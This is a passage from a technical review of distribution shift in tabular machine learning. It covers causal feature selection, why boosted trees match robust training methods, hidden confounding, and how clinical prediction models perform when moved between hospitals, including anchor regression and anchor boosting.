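Another approach keeps the training objective the same and removes columns. For example, diabetes makes high blood pressure more likely, so blood pressure helps predict diabetes even though it isn't a cause. Better treatment of blood pressure in one state could weaken the association there. The relationship between diabetes and its causes might be more stable, so a model restricted to causes might transfer better.

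A theorem supports this hope when the table includes every direct cause of the outcome, the causes produce the outcome in the same way in every domain, and the features may otherwise change by any amount. Under the usual further assumptions about the form of the model, the predictor based on the direct causes then has the lowest worst-case error. If a predictor also relies on a consequence of the outcome, its error has no limit, because that consequence may change by any amount. On a milder shift, however, a predictor that uses more information can be considerably more accurate.

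Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, tested the idea on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted each task's features with help from published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A broader set, called arguably causal, added features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them.

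For diabetes, the causal features include sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set adds features such as obesity, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but which people may also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are anti-causal features, meaning the outcome affects them. The causal sets are often small, with 6 of 26 features for diabetes, 5 of 24 for income and 6 of 7,492 for each of the two intensive care tasks.

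Nastl and Hardt then trained TableShift's methods on each set, with 50 tuning trials per method. They compared the best combinations of source and target accuracy that each set allowed. Models with all the features were at least as accurate as the others in both source and target on every task, within the error bars, and the arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal one. (The paper claims this for all 16 tasks, but its detailed counts are out of 14.)

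The causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy either. On 7 of the 14 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal ones. The causal set had the smaller drop only in predicting death in intensive care, where its models simply predicted the more common outcome. On six tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome.

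Some of this was expected, because a model with six columns has less information than one with thousands, and the strict definition probably excludes real causes. The arguably causal sets are a better test, since they should contain every direct cause in the table. On 13 of the 14 tasks, the drop for models trained on these sets was indistinguishable from the drop for models trained on all features, so leaving out the other columns did not measurably improve robustness.

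The comparison is slightly biased towards all features because Nastl and Hardt added the best models from the TableShift study, which had 100 tuning trials and presumably used every column. The results are so consistent that this is unlikely to matter much. The conclusions also held when they measured balanced accuracy, which gives both outcome classes equal weight, and when they reclassified single features. The one exception was ASSISTments, where dropping a column with very many categories substantially raised the causal set's accuracy in both source and target.

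Models that used only anti-causal features were no better than a constant prediction in the source domain on any of the five tasks that had such features, and they did extremely badly in the target domain on two of the five. But adding anti-causal features to the causal ones significantly improved target accuracy.

IRM and VREx look for stable relations without requiring anyone to sort the columns by hand. On all eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt tested them, they had lower source and target accuracy than ordinary methods trained on all features or on the arguably causal ones. On six of the eight, at least one of them performed about as well as models trained on the hand-picked causal features. The two approaches may have found similar stable relations, or both may just be weak predictors.

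Nastl and Hardt don't think their results contradict the theory. They think typical tables are unlikely to satisfy its assumptions, because tables rarely record every cause, and even a true cause can have different effects in different places. For example, they note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

Nastl and Hardt also point to a medical case where causal methods may be useful. Researchers trained a model on hospital records to find pneumonia patients at low enough risk to be treated at home. In those records, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this association could recommend home treatment for asthmatic patients, who would then lose the care that had kept their risk low. Using the model would change how doctors treat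 patients, and none of TableShift's splits reproduces such a change. Nastl and Hardt conclude that showing the value of causal methods will require different benchmark datasets from those now available.

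## Why boosted trees keep up

Boosted trees are trained in the ordinary way, without information about the target, yet methods designed for distribution shift rarely beat them. The best-supported explanation is that trees fit the source data well and much of that advantage carries over to the target. Other explanations are the design of the comparisons, the ease of tuning trees, or the limits on what any method can learn from source data.

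### Source accuracy carries over

Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across TableShift's 15 tasks and 19 methods. They infer that better source accuracy is likely to bring better target accuracy, but the correlation is almost no evidence for this because it pools all the tasks, and tasks differ much more than methods do. A rule that ignores the features and always predicts the source's more common outcome would have a correlation of 0.84 between source and target accuracy across the same 15 tasks, based on the base rates in the TableShift paper.

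Comparing methods on the same tasks gives stronger evidence. Across the 14 methods compared earlier on nine shared tasks, the correlation between average source accuracy and average target accuracy is 0.98, or 0.96 without the three weakest methods (VREx, IRM and MixUp).

The relation between source and target accuracy is less reliable within single tasks. It is strong for college completion (0.92 across 19 methods) and absent for home equity loans (about zero across 12). On the loan task, a constant prediction scores 74.5% in the source and 43.1% in the target, while CatBoost scores 72.7% and 58.2%. The source test set has only 278 rows, so CatBoost classified just five fewer borrowers correctly there, and source accuracy did not indicate which model would do better in the target. On public insurance, ten of the eleven methods have source accuracies between 80.3% and 81.4%, but their target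 accuracies range from 58.8% to 69.0%.

Liu and colleagues studied the relation differently. TableShift keeps one tuned model per method and pools the tasks, whereas they took one source-target pair at a time and plotted all 200 configurations of each of 22 methods. They then fitted a straight line and reported R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains. (TableShift's correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an R² of 0.66.)

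| Source and target | Conditional share of the drop | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 0% | 0.841 |
| Public coverage, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 0.379 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 0.371 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.191 |
| Taxi, New York City to Bogotá | 100% | 0.511 |

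The line fits best for the two pairs with mainly covariate shift. This makes sense because what a model gains by learning p(y|x) more closely in the source still holds in the target, whereas under conditional shift part of it is wrong there. But the fit doesn't get steadily worse as the conditional share rises. Among the five mainly conditional pairs, taxi has the largest conditional share and the best fit.

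Some of the poor fits may come from configurations that nobody would use. Answering "no" for every worker is 58.9% accurate in California and 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, where high incomes are much rarer. The tuned XGBoost model is about 81% accurate in California and 72% in Puerto Rico. A configuration that has learned almost nothing can therefore do very well in Puerto Rico, and a group of such configurations would weaken the fit. A developer who chooses models by source accuracy would never pick one, so a low R² over all configurations doesn't show that source accuracy is a bad way to choose among good models.

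The age pair has the highest R² in the table, but its XGBoost model still loses 11.2 points, so a close fit doesn't guarantee a small drop either.

### The model and the training objective

Both suites ran their DRO methods on an MLP and compared them with trees. Separating the effect of the model from that of the objective would require training each kind of model with and without DRO, but the original suites do not include boosted trees trained with DRO.

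Compared with ordinary training, DRO raised the MLP's target accuracy on five of the 15 TableShift tasks, lowered it on five and made no visible difference on five. The largest gain was 3.5 points, on public insurance, from 61.2% to 64.7%, but XGBoost with ordinary training still did better there, at 66.1%. The largest loss was 16.7 points, on hypertension, where the DRO model had exactly the same scores as a constant prediction.

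Gardner and colleagues partly tested the missing combination in a small trial of Group DRO on three stronger networks, where it mostly brought no gain. One of the networks was NODE, which consists of soft decision trees and was the closest model in the trial to a boosted tree. Each question in a soft tree has a graded answer instead of a yes or no, so the loss changes smoothly and Group DRO can train it. But the trial covered only one kind of DRO, on a handful of tasks.

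The expanded 2025 WhyShift study found that DRO's performance depends more on the underlying model and its settings than on the ambiguity set. The July 2024 revision, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), had already reported this from 60,000 configurations on five datasets.

This evidence is a reason not to attribute the whole gap between DRO and XGBoost to the robust objective, but it doesn't show that robust objectives would improve boosted trees. The imbalance and fairness methods in WhyShift used XGBoost as their base and performed about as well as XGBoost alone.

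### Tuning and subgroups

Some of the advantage may come from how easily trees can be tuned. The TableShift researchers had already studied this in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022), which compares more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model across eight datasets. The 17 include four tree ensembles, seven robust methods that train an MLP, and three fairness methods built on boosted trees.

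In each dataset, two recorded traits, usually race and sex, divide people into four groups. The researchers measured overall accuracy, accuracy in the worst group (the one with the lowest accuracy) and the largest accuracy gap between groups. Ordinary training optimizes neither worst-group accuracy nor the gap, but tree ensembles matched or beat the other methods on both. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than the DRO methods both overall and in the worst group. Other methods had higher worst-group accuracy than trees on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant.

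The trees were also less sensitive to how the researchers chose among configurations. Chi-square DRO and Group DRO had significantly lower worst-group accuracy when the researchers picked the configuration with the lowest CVaR loss (the average loss over the worst-predicted rows) than when they picked the one with the highest overall accuracy. For trees, the two rules gave similar results. Overall and worst-group accuracy usually rose together, with a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and methods.

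To test sensitivity to settings, the researchers removed configurations that did badly on every dataset, ranked the rest, and found that accuracy fell more slowly down the ranking for trees. Trees also took much less compute to train. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 XGBoost runs took one CPU-day, while 3,250 runs of chi-square DRO took 58 GPU-days, or roughly 7 seconds per run against 26 minutes, on different hardware.

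Sensitivity to settings matters in TableShift because every method gets the same 100 tuning trials, and a sensitive method is more likely to end up with a poor configuration. But the earlier study searched much larger grids and the trees still kept up, so a small tuning budget is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (XGBoost did get more configurations than chi-square DRO, which gave it more chances at a high score.)

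This is weaker evidence about how a model would perform in another state. All four groups were in the training data, and the researchers class a change in the groups' shares as a kind of covariate shift. Liu and colleagues also found little relative regret between the largest and smallest groups in five of these eight datasets. Trees that do well on these groups could still fail when outcomes follow a different pattern.

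The 2022 study doesn't identify why trees do well on subgroups, but it suggests that the likely reason is their strong overall accuracy, which could come from the way trees divide up the data or from combining many models. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) gives some support to the second idea, citing work by Gorishniy and colleagues in which ensembles helped tabular models cope with shift. If combining models is what matters, ensembles of neural networks should close much of the gap.

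### What reweighting can supply

A more theoretical explanation is that robust methods only reweight source rows, and reweighting cannot reveal how outcomes depend on the features in the target. Liu and colleagues make the related point that under severe conditional shift, the source may contain no useful information about p(y|x) in the target. How well this argument holds depends on what determines the weights.

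In the two-group example, the outcome rate rises from 0.2 in the source to 0.4 in the target for group A, and from 0.6 to 0.8 for group B. Weights that depend only on recorded features leave the source rates at 0.2 and 0.6. The same is true of weights that balance men and women when sex is one of the columns. Group DRO over domains is slightly less restricted because it can blend several domains' outcome rates, but the result must stay between the lowest and highest of them.

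Weights on outcome classes can change p(y|x), but only by multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor. That happens to be enough here. If each positive row counts 8/3 times as much as a negative one, training on the source gives probabilities of exactly 0.4 and 0.8. But no one can work out that factor from the source data. In the Puerto Rican income data, where a strict label shift doesn't fit, no single factor is likely to work.

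CVaR and chi-square DRO weight each row separately, so the worst-case population can have a very different p(y|x) from the source. These methods can therefore represent a conditional shift, but they have no information about which shift will occur. To turn the source into this target, a positive row in A must count double, which CVaR DRO allows only if α is 0.5 or less. With α = 0.5, it also allows a population in which exactly half of each group has the outcome. No predictor can beat a coin flip on that population, so the one with the lowest worst-case loss gives everyone a probability of 0.5.

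The table shows the average log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.

| Training | Probabilities for A and B | Loss in source | Loss in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on source rows | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| CVaR DRO with α = 0.5, on source rows | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary, on target rows | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

DRO limits the loss, and its loss in the target is slightly lower than that of ordinary training. But it no longer distinguishes A from B. Giving everyone the same answer is 50% accurate in this target, compared with 65% for the ordinary model, so DRO would score much worse on a benchmark that measures accuracy. The last row also shows that the predictor that suits the target does worse in the source, a trade-off that Liu and colleagues describe.

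The argument doesn't apply to IRM, VREx or feature alignment, because they don't depend on finding the right weights. They rely on what is stable across the training domains staying stable in the target, which can fail for other reasons.

Boosted trees with ordinary training also have no information about the target's p(y|x), so the argument can explain why robust methods gain so little under conditional shift, but not why trees would outperform them.

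It also can't explain why DRO did poorly between years in New York, where most of the loss came from covariate shift. Part of the reason may be that reweighting does little for a flexible model with plenty of data. Under covariate shift, the best prediction for a given kind of person stays the same when that kind becomes more or less common. Weights help when the model is too simple to fit everyone, or when some kinds of people are rare in the source data. Reweighting by age did help in one of the tests by Cai and colleagues.

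### Hidden confounding

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why ordinary training on all features works well. It assumes that a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the features and the outcome, has a different distribution in each domain. A change in that distribution can shift p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y) at once. The joint distribution of features and outcome stays the same for people with the same value of the confounder, but nobody can use this because the value isn't in the table.

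In their simulation, the outcome rises with a feature inside every domain, but domains with higher values of the feature have lower outcomes on average. A linear regression on the pooled rows learns that the outcome falls as the feature rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox. IRM, VREx and Group DRO behave similarly. Giving the regression summary statistics of the feature in each domain, such as its mean and quantiles, restores the correct direction. Adding a column with information about the confounder further improves predictions in new domains.

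Reddy and colleagues measure a model's success by mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let D be the domain and φ the information that a model extracts from the features. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Y; φ) = I(Y; φ | D) + I(Y; D) − I(Y; D | φ)

The left side is how much information φ gives about the outcome overall. On the right, the first term is how much it gives within each domain. The second term is how much outcomes differ between domains, which the model can't change. The last term is the remaining conditional shift, which is how much information the domain still gives about the outcome once φ is known. A useful column raises the first term or lowers the last, and it can do so without being a cause of the outcome.

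The employer example can test this. The unrecorded variable is whether a person lives near a large employer, which is true of a quarter of people in the source and three quarters in the target. Suppose the table gains a column for short commutes, which 90% of people near the employer have and 10% of others. A short commute has no effect on the outcome. Without this column, the outcome rate in group A rises by 20 points, from 0.20 to 0.40. With it, the rate rises from 0.40 to 0.49 among people with short commutes and from 0.11 to 0.20 among the rest, or by about 9 points in each case. The non-causal column has removed more than half of the conditional shift. (Decisions at a 50% threshold stay the same, so accuracy alone wouldn't show the improvement.)

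The benefit depends on commutes having the same relation to the employer in both places. If nobody in the target had a short commute, the model would predict 0.11 for everyone in A when the true rate was 0.40, an error of 29 points, compared with 20 points without the column. Reddy and colleagues' argument supports adding columns whose link to the confounder is stable, but it doesn't show that every available column will help in a new domain. The identity has the same limit, because it describes an average over a given set of domains and doesn't cover domains outside that set.

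Nastl and Hardt's results, which Reddy and colleagues set out to explain, fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that more columns contain more information about the outcome. Using all features did at least as well as using only the causal or arguably causal ones, in both the source and the target. If the extra columns were mainly compensating for a shifting confounder, they should also reduce the drop in accuracy from source to target. They did so on half of the tasks compared with the small causal set, but almost never compared with the larger, arguably causal set.

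Reddy and colleagues also report that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks, and that models which learn more domain-specific relations tend to be more accurate on both source and target data. The evidence for hidden confounding has to be indirect, since the confounder isn't recorded. The correlation with accuracy could arise because better models learn more relations of every kind.

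If the theory is right, it can explain why ordinary training beats methods such as IRM, which discard domain-specific relations. But hidden confounding doesn't explain why CatBoost does better than an MLP with ordinary training, because both use the same columns.

### Target accuracy and robustness

A model can have high target accuracy because it loses little accuracy under the shift or because it had higher source accuracy to begin with. A fair test of robustness therefore compares models with about the same source accuracy. CatBoost and NODE can be compared this way on eight TableShift tasks, where their source accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points. The table leaves out blood lead and sepsis, on which both models do about as well as a constant prediction.

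| Task | CatBoost source (%) | NODE source (%) | CatBoost target (%) | NODE target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 87.7 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Food stamps | 84.9 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Readmission | 65.9 | 65.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Hypertension | 67.0 | 67.0 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Income | 83.2 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Public insurance | 81.4 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
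| Voting | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 85.1 |

On every task except public insurance, seven of the eight, the two target accuracies are also within about half a point of each other, a gap that luck in tuning could produce. NODE has a tree-like structure, so this comparison can't rule out that trees in general are more robust than other models. But XGBoost also has no consistent advantage over ordinary networks with similar source accuracy. On college completion, XGBoost and the neural network TabTransformer both score 94.2% in the source, and TabTransformer scores 1.5 points higher in the target.

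WhyShift also found that tree ensembles lost about as much accuracy as other models. Boosted trees are therefore a sensible default when nothing is known about the target, but they still lose accuracy under shift. On TableShift's public insurance task, CatBoost has the highest target accuracy of any method, yet it loses 12.4 points.

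## Models moved from one hospital to another

When a model is moved to a new hospital, the patients differ, and the tests doctors order, how staff record results, the treatments they give and the definition of the outcome may differ too. None of TableShift's clinical tasks holds out a hospital, so the evidence comes from other studies. Most concern ICUs, for which several public databases record vital signs and laboratory results over time.

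### What changes between hospitals

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained neural networks on four ICU databases: AUMCdb from Amsterdam, HiRID from Switzerland, MIMIC-IV from Boston and eICU from 208 US hospitals. The patient mix differs a lot between them. About 72% of the Amsterdam stays were surgical, while 79% of the eICU stays were medical. Differences in age or blood pressure are covariate shifts, because both are columns in the data. Admission type is not a column, so if surgical and medical patients with the same measurements have different risks, the difference in admission types produces a conditional shift.

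Some columns depend as much on the examination as on the patient. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* compares children with appendicitis symptoms in two German cities. The appendix was visible on ultrasound in 64.5% of the children in Regensburg and 24.3% in Düsseldorf. The difference may be due more to equipment and examiners than to the children.

Units and coding conventions also differ between hospitals. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, moved models between MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital, and a university hospital in Dresden. They first had to convert glucose to a common unit, since 7 mmol/L is about 126 mg/dL. Differences in conventions are harder to spot. For patients who breathe without a ventilator, Dresden seems to record inspired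 oxygen as 21%, the level in room air, while 46% of the Boston patients have no inspired oxygen value. Models trained in Boston associate low values with a higher risk of death, while models trained in Dresden associate them with a lower risk.

Treatment policy can cause a conditional shift by changing what a drug record implies about a patient. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be much the same everywhere, but doctors give them to very ill patients, so a record of the drug also predicts death. How strongly it does so depends on how readily the hospital prescribes vasopressors.

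A change in how the outcome is defined or decided is also a conditional shift, even if the patients are identical. In the study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, a suspected infection in Amsterdam or Boston required both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. The other two databases had little or no culture data, so antibiotics alone were enough, which affects who counts as having sepsis. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* covers a more extreme case, a model that predicts whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The model did very well on data from many institutions but much worse at a single hospital, probably because a child's place of care depends on local beds, staffing and protocols.

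### What a missing test means

Hospitals differ greatly in which measurements they have. Lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, is missing for 40% of patients in Boston and 0.3% in Dresden, while respiratory rate is missing for 0.2% in Boston and 42% in Dresden.

A missing test result can be informative when doctors order the test because they are worried about a patient. Suppose 20% of patients look severely ill and 30% of these die, while 5% of the others die, so the overall death rate is 10%. The first hospital tests 90% of the patients who look ill and 10% of the rest. The second tests 60% of patients regardless of their condition.

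| Hospital | Share tested | Death rate if tested | Death rate if not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, tests mainly the ill | 26% | 22% | 6% |
| Second, tests regardless of illness | 60% | 10% | 10% |

The two hospitals have the same patients and the same deaths, but the column that records whether a test was done has both a covariate shift and a conditional shift between them. A model trained on that column at the first hospital would predict an average risk of death of 15.7% at the second, where 10% of patients die.

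Rockenschaub and colleagues and Londschien and colleagues gave their models markers for missing values. Bohlen and colleagues instead filled each gap with values from similar patients, which hides the gaps from the model but doesn't remove the problem. Albumin, a blood protein, is missing for 73% of their Boston patients and 29% of those in Dresden. The Boston models associate high albumin with lower mortality, in line with medical research, while the Dresden models associate it with higher mortality. Bohlen and colleagues suspect confounding specific to one dataset. Differences in who gets the test could be one source.

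### Scores at hospitals outside the training data

These studies mostly report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Models don't always perform worse at hospitals left out of training. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted death in hospital for 30,680 eICU patients from their first 48 hours of data. They trained a neural network on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested it in the South, where its AUC was 0.879. A network trained on the South reached 0.852, probably because it had fewer patients. *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center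 routine coagulation test* also found no drop when models trained on eight hospitals were tested on two others, and tree ensembles remained the most competitive. That test used equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so it left out any difference in base rates.

Performance can drop sharply when a model is moved to another country. In the study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, a model for acute kidney injury had an AUC of 0.885 in Amsterdam and about 0.675 at the eICU hospitals. Comparing a model's scores before and after a move can also hide a loss. Their sepsis model, trained on eICU, scored 0.749 there and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston scored 0.824, which is 0.055 higher than the transferred model.

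Bohlen and colleagues tested boosted trees and neural networks on three outcomes, moving models in both directions between Boston and Dresden. All the models for death in the ICU lost 0.06 to 0.12 in AUC. For stays of a week or more, XGBoost fell from 0.784 in Boston to 0.583 in Dresden, where the best locally trained model scored 0.737. About 0.05 of that loss arose because the outcome is harder to predict in Dresden, and a local model could have recovered the other 0.15. Models trained in Dresden lost only 0.01 to 0.09 in Boston. The two hospitals probably follow different rules for discharging patients.

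After a move, the best model was always logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine (EBM), never XGBoost. An EBM is also made of boosted trees, so boosting itself doesn't explain why XGBoost transferred badly. Unlike XGBoost, which can learn complicated interactions, an EBM adds up a separate effect for each feature. TableShift's 19 methods included neither logistic regression nor EBM, so its ranking of boosted trees doesn't contradict this result. Bohlen and colleagues tested each model 25 times per scenario and report significant differences, but the evidence is thin because all 25 tests use the same two hospitals.

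A model's performance at one new hospital is a poor predictor of its performance at another. *Artificial intelligence based multispecialty mortality prediction models for septic shock* reports AUCs from 0.662 to 0.808 for one model on four external patient groups.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration when base rates differ

ICU mortality in the data of Rockenschaub and colleagues ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in Amsterdam. A rule that predicts survival for everyone would be 94.5% accurate in eICU and 84.2% accurate in Amsterdam, but its AUC would be 0.5 in both. This is a good reason to prefer the AUC, which doesn't change under a strict label shift. However, the AUC doesn't detect some problems, as in the earlier two-group example, where the model predicts a risk of 20% for group A and 60% for group B.

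| Distribution | Base rate | Accuracy | AUC | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 30% | 75% | 0.68 | 30% |
| Target, shares swapped | 50% | 65% | 0.65 | 50% |
| Target, outcome rates raised | 50% | 65% | 0.65 | 30% |
| Target, strict label shift | 50% | 68% | 0.68 | 33% |

Like accuracy, the AUC is the same under the pure covariate shift and the pure conditional shift. Only calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, differs between them. Poor calibration doesn't prove conditional shift, however, because a real model may have been wrong about some kinds of patient from the start, and those patients may be more common at the new hospital.

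Predicted risks can be badly wrong even when the AUC is unchanged. If mortality rose from 5.5% to 15.8% through a strict label shift, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 26%.

Which model is best often depends on the measure. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* moved models for patients with septic shock from MIMIC-IV to eICU. A boosted tree model had the higher AUC (0.730 against 0.696), but an elastic net, a form of regression, had the higher accuracy (70.0% against 68.9%). The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.08 for the trees and 0.33 for the elastic net. The elastic net's predicted differences in log-odds between patients were therefore about three times too large, an error that could not be seen from its accuracy or AUC.

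ICU studies also use the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), which is higher when fewer of a model's alarms are false. Random guessing gets an AuPRC equal to the base rate. In the databases of Londschien and colleagues, the rate of circulatory failure ranges from 1.2% to 17.8%, so an AuPRC of 0.178 would be far better than guessing in one database but no better than guessing in another.

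### Pooling hospitals or changing the objective

A developer with data from several hospitals can pool it and train a model in the ordinary way. Rockenschaub and colleagues did this with three of four databases at a time and tested on the fourth. They then trained on the same three databases with five robustness methods, including Group DRO, CORAL and VREx. For each outcome, the table shows the databases where locally trained models had the lowest and highest AUC.

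| Outcome | New database | Trained locally | Pooled, ordinary training | Pooled, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | HiRID | 0.842 | 0.791 | 0.801 |
| Death in the ICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| Acute kidney injury | HiRID | 0.826 | 0.683 | 0.686 |
| Acute kidney injury | AUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 | 0.785 |

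(The paper also gives slightly higher local scores for sepsis, 0.749 and 0.824, which are the ones compared above.)

Pooling training data from several databases can substantially improve a model's performance in a new one. The kidney injury model had an AUC of about 0.675 at the eICU hospitals when trained on Amsterdam data alone, and 0.804 when trained on all three other databases. For sepsis in Boston, pooling raised the AUC less, from 0.769 with eICU data alone to 0.787. Changing the training objective added very little. Averaged over all twelve combinations of outcome and new database, Group DRO raised the AUC by 0.001, and the other four methods lowered it. VREx had the largest single gain, from 0.683 to 0.754 for kidney injury in HiRID, but it lowered the AUC for the same outcome in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

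The pooled models were only about as good as the best model trained on a single database. Much of the benefit of pooling may therefore come from including a hospital similar to the new one, without the developer having to know in advance which hospital that is. In the published version of the study, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024) conclude that good performance still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data. This could also explain why models transferred so easily between US regions in eICU, since with some 200 hospitals almost any new one has a close match. Pooling didn't fix calibration, and the pooled models often overestimated risk.

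In the eICU test by Zhang and colleagues, seven robustness methods had AUCs between 0.856 and 0.876, slightly below ordinary training, but they had little chance to help because the shift had not reduced performance. The researchers therefore created a severe shift by adding a column that copied the outcome. The copy was wrong for 10% of patients on average in the training regions and for 90% in the South. Ordinary training relied on the column, and its AUC fell to 0.305, worse than guessing. The best robustness method reached 0.400, far below the AUC of about 0.87 for a model without the column.

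### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues report more success with anchor regression, a method that penalizes systematic errors in any group of training rows. Here the groups, or anchors, are the databases. Let r be a patient's residual, the true value minus the prediction, and let r̄_e be the average residual among the n_e rows of database e. The method minimizes

Σ_e [ Σ_i r_i² + (γ − 1) n_e r̄_e² ]

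where the inner sum covers the rows of database e. This is equal to

Σ_e n_e [ (variance of r in e) + γ r̄_e² ]

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on the part of the error that a whole database shares.

Suppose one model has a residual variance of 0.30 at each of two equally large hospitals, but its predictions are on average 0.1 too low at the first and 0.1 too high at the second. A second model relies less on the feature that causes these errors, so its average residual is zero at both hospitals, but its variance is 0.32. Ordinary training selects the first model, because its mean squared error is 0.31 against 0.32. Anchor regression with γ = 4 gives the first model a score of 0.30 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.34, so it selects the second. This score equals the first model's error at a new hospital where the same shift is twice as large, since its predictions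 there would be off by 0.2 on average and its error would be 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. Setting γ to 4 thus prepares the model for shifts in the same direction as those in the training data but twice as large. For linear models, and under assumptions about how hospitals differ, anchor regression minimizes the worst-case error over all such shifts.

VREx penalizes differences in loss between hospitals, so a hospital with unpredictable patients increases the penalty. Anchor regression avoids this problem because random errors average out, but some systematic errors do too. It doesn't penalize a model that overestimates risk for young patients and underestimates it for old ones if the errors cancel within each hospital.

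### Anchor boosting

Anchor boosting applies the same loss to trees. Instead of the plain residuals, it fits each new tree to

r_i + (γ − 1) r̄_e

With γ = 4, a patient with a residual of 0.5, in a database with an average residual of 0.1, is treated as having a residual of 0.8. This gives errors shared across a database more weight when the tree is fitted. The algorithm then sets the values of all the tree's leaves together to minimize the anchor loss exactly. An earlier version without this step failed to converge when γ was 50 or more. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method uses a similar residual derived from the predicted probabilities. The linear theory doesn't apply to trees, so the case for anchor boosting is almost entirely empirical.

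Londschien and colleagues tested both versions on about 400,000 patients from nine databases. They held out each of six core databases in turn and trained on the other five. The remaining three were so different that they served only as targets: a group of Chicago-area hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at another Chinese hospital.

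In predicting creatinine (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead, anchor boosting had a mean squared error about 1% lower than ordinary boosting (γ = 1) on four of the nine databases and about 3% lower at the children's hospital. It also improved the AuPRC for acute kidney injury by about 1% on some databases and 4% at the children's hospital.

Londschien and colleagues argue that the margin matters more than it appears to. They counted how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. In the best cases, the anchor penalty about doubled that number. They also cite a finding by Burger and colleagues, on much the same data, that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If that applies here, the penalty occasionally helps as much as quadrupling the outside data. The margin can still look small because error falls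 slowly with sample size, and even doubling the number of patients may reduce it by only 1%.

There are reasons to discount these best cases. The most impressive one for boosting is MIMIC-III, but its patients come from the same Boston hospital as those in MIMIC-IV, which was in the training data. The test therefore covered earlier years and different record-keeping software, but not a new hospital. At the children's hospital, where the error fell most, training on fewer than 100 local patients was enough to match the outside model, with or without the penalty.

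The gains also depend on choosing γ well. Holding out each training database in turn usually selects a γ between 1 and 4, which is too small for the most unusual hospitals, so a developer would often miss the best result. Linear anchor regression also helped on some targets when the anchors were diagnosis codes or individual patients instead of databases. Londschien and colleagues interpret this as the method tolerating violations of its assumptions, but it could also mean that part of the gain comes from restraining the model in general and has little to do with differences between hospitals.

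### Covariate or conditional shift

None of these four ICU studies separates the drop in performance due to covariate shift from the drop due to conditional shift. *Why did the Model Fail?* used causal attribution to do this for eight US hospitals, but the shift it studied was partly artificial.

Of the four studies, the one by Bohlen and colleagues comes closest to identifying the kind of shift. They found that the ranges of the features in Boston and Dresden overlapped by more than 90%, so few patients were unlike those in the training data. The reversed effects of oxygen and albumin therefore suggest conditional shift, but they don't show how much of the loss in performance it caused. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that such visible reversals explain why XGBoost lost more than simpler models, since all the models learned similar ones.

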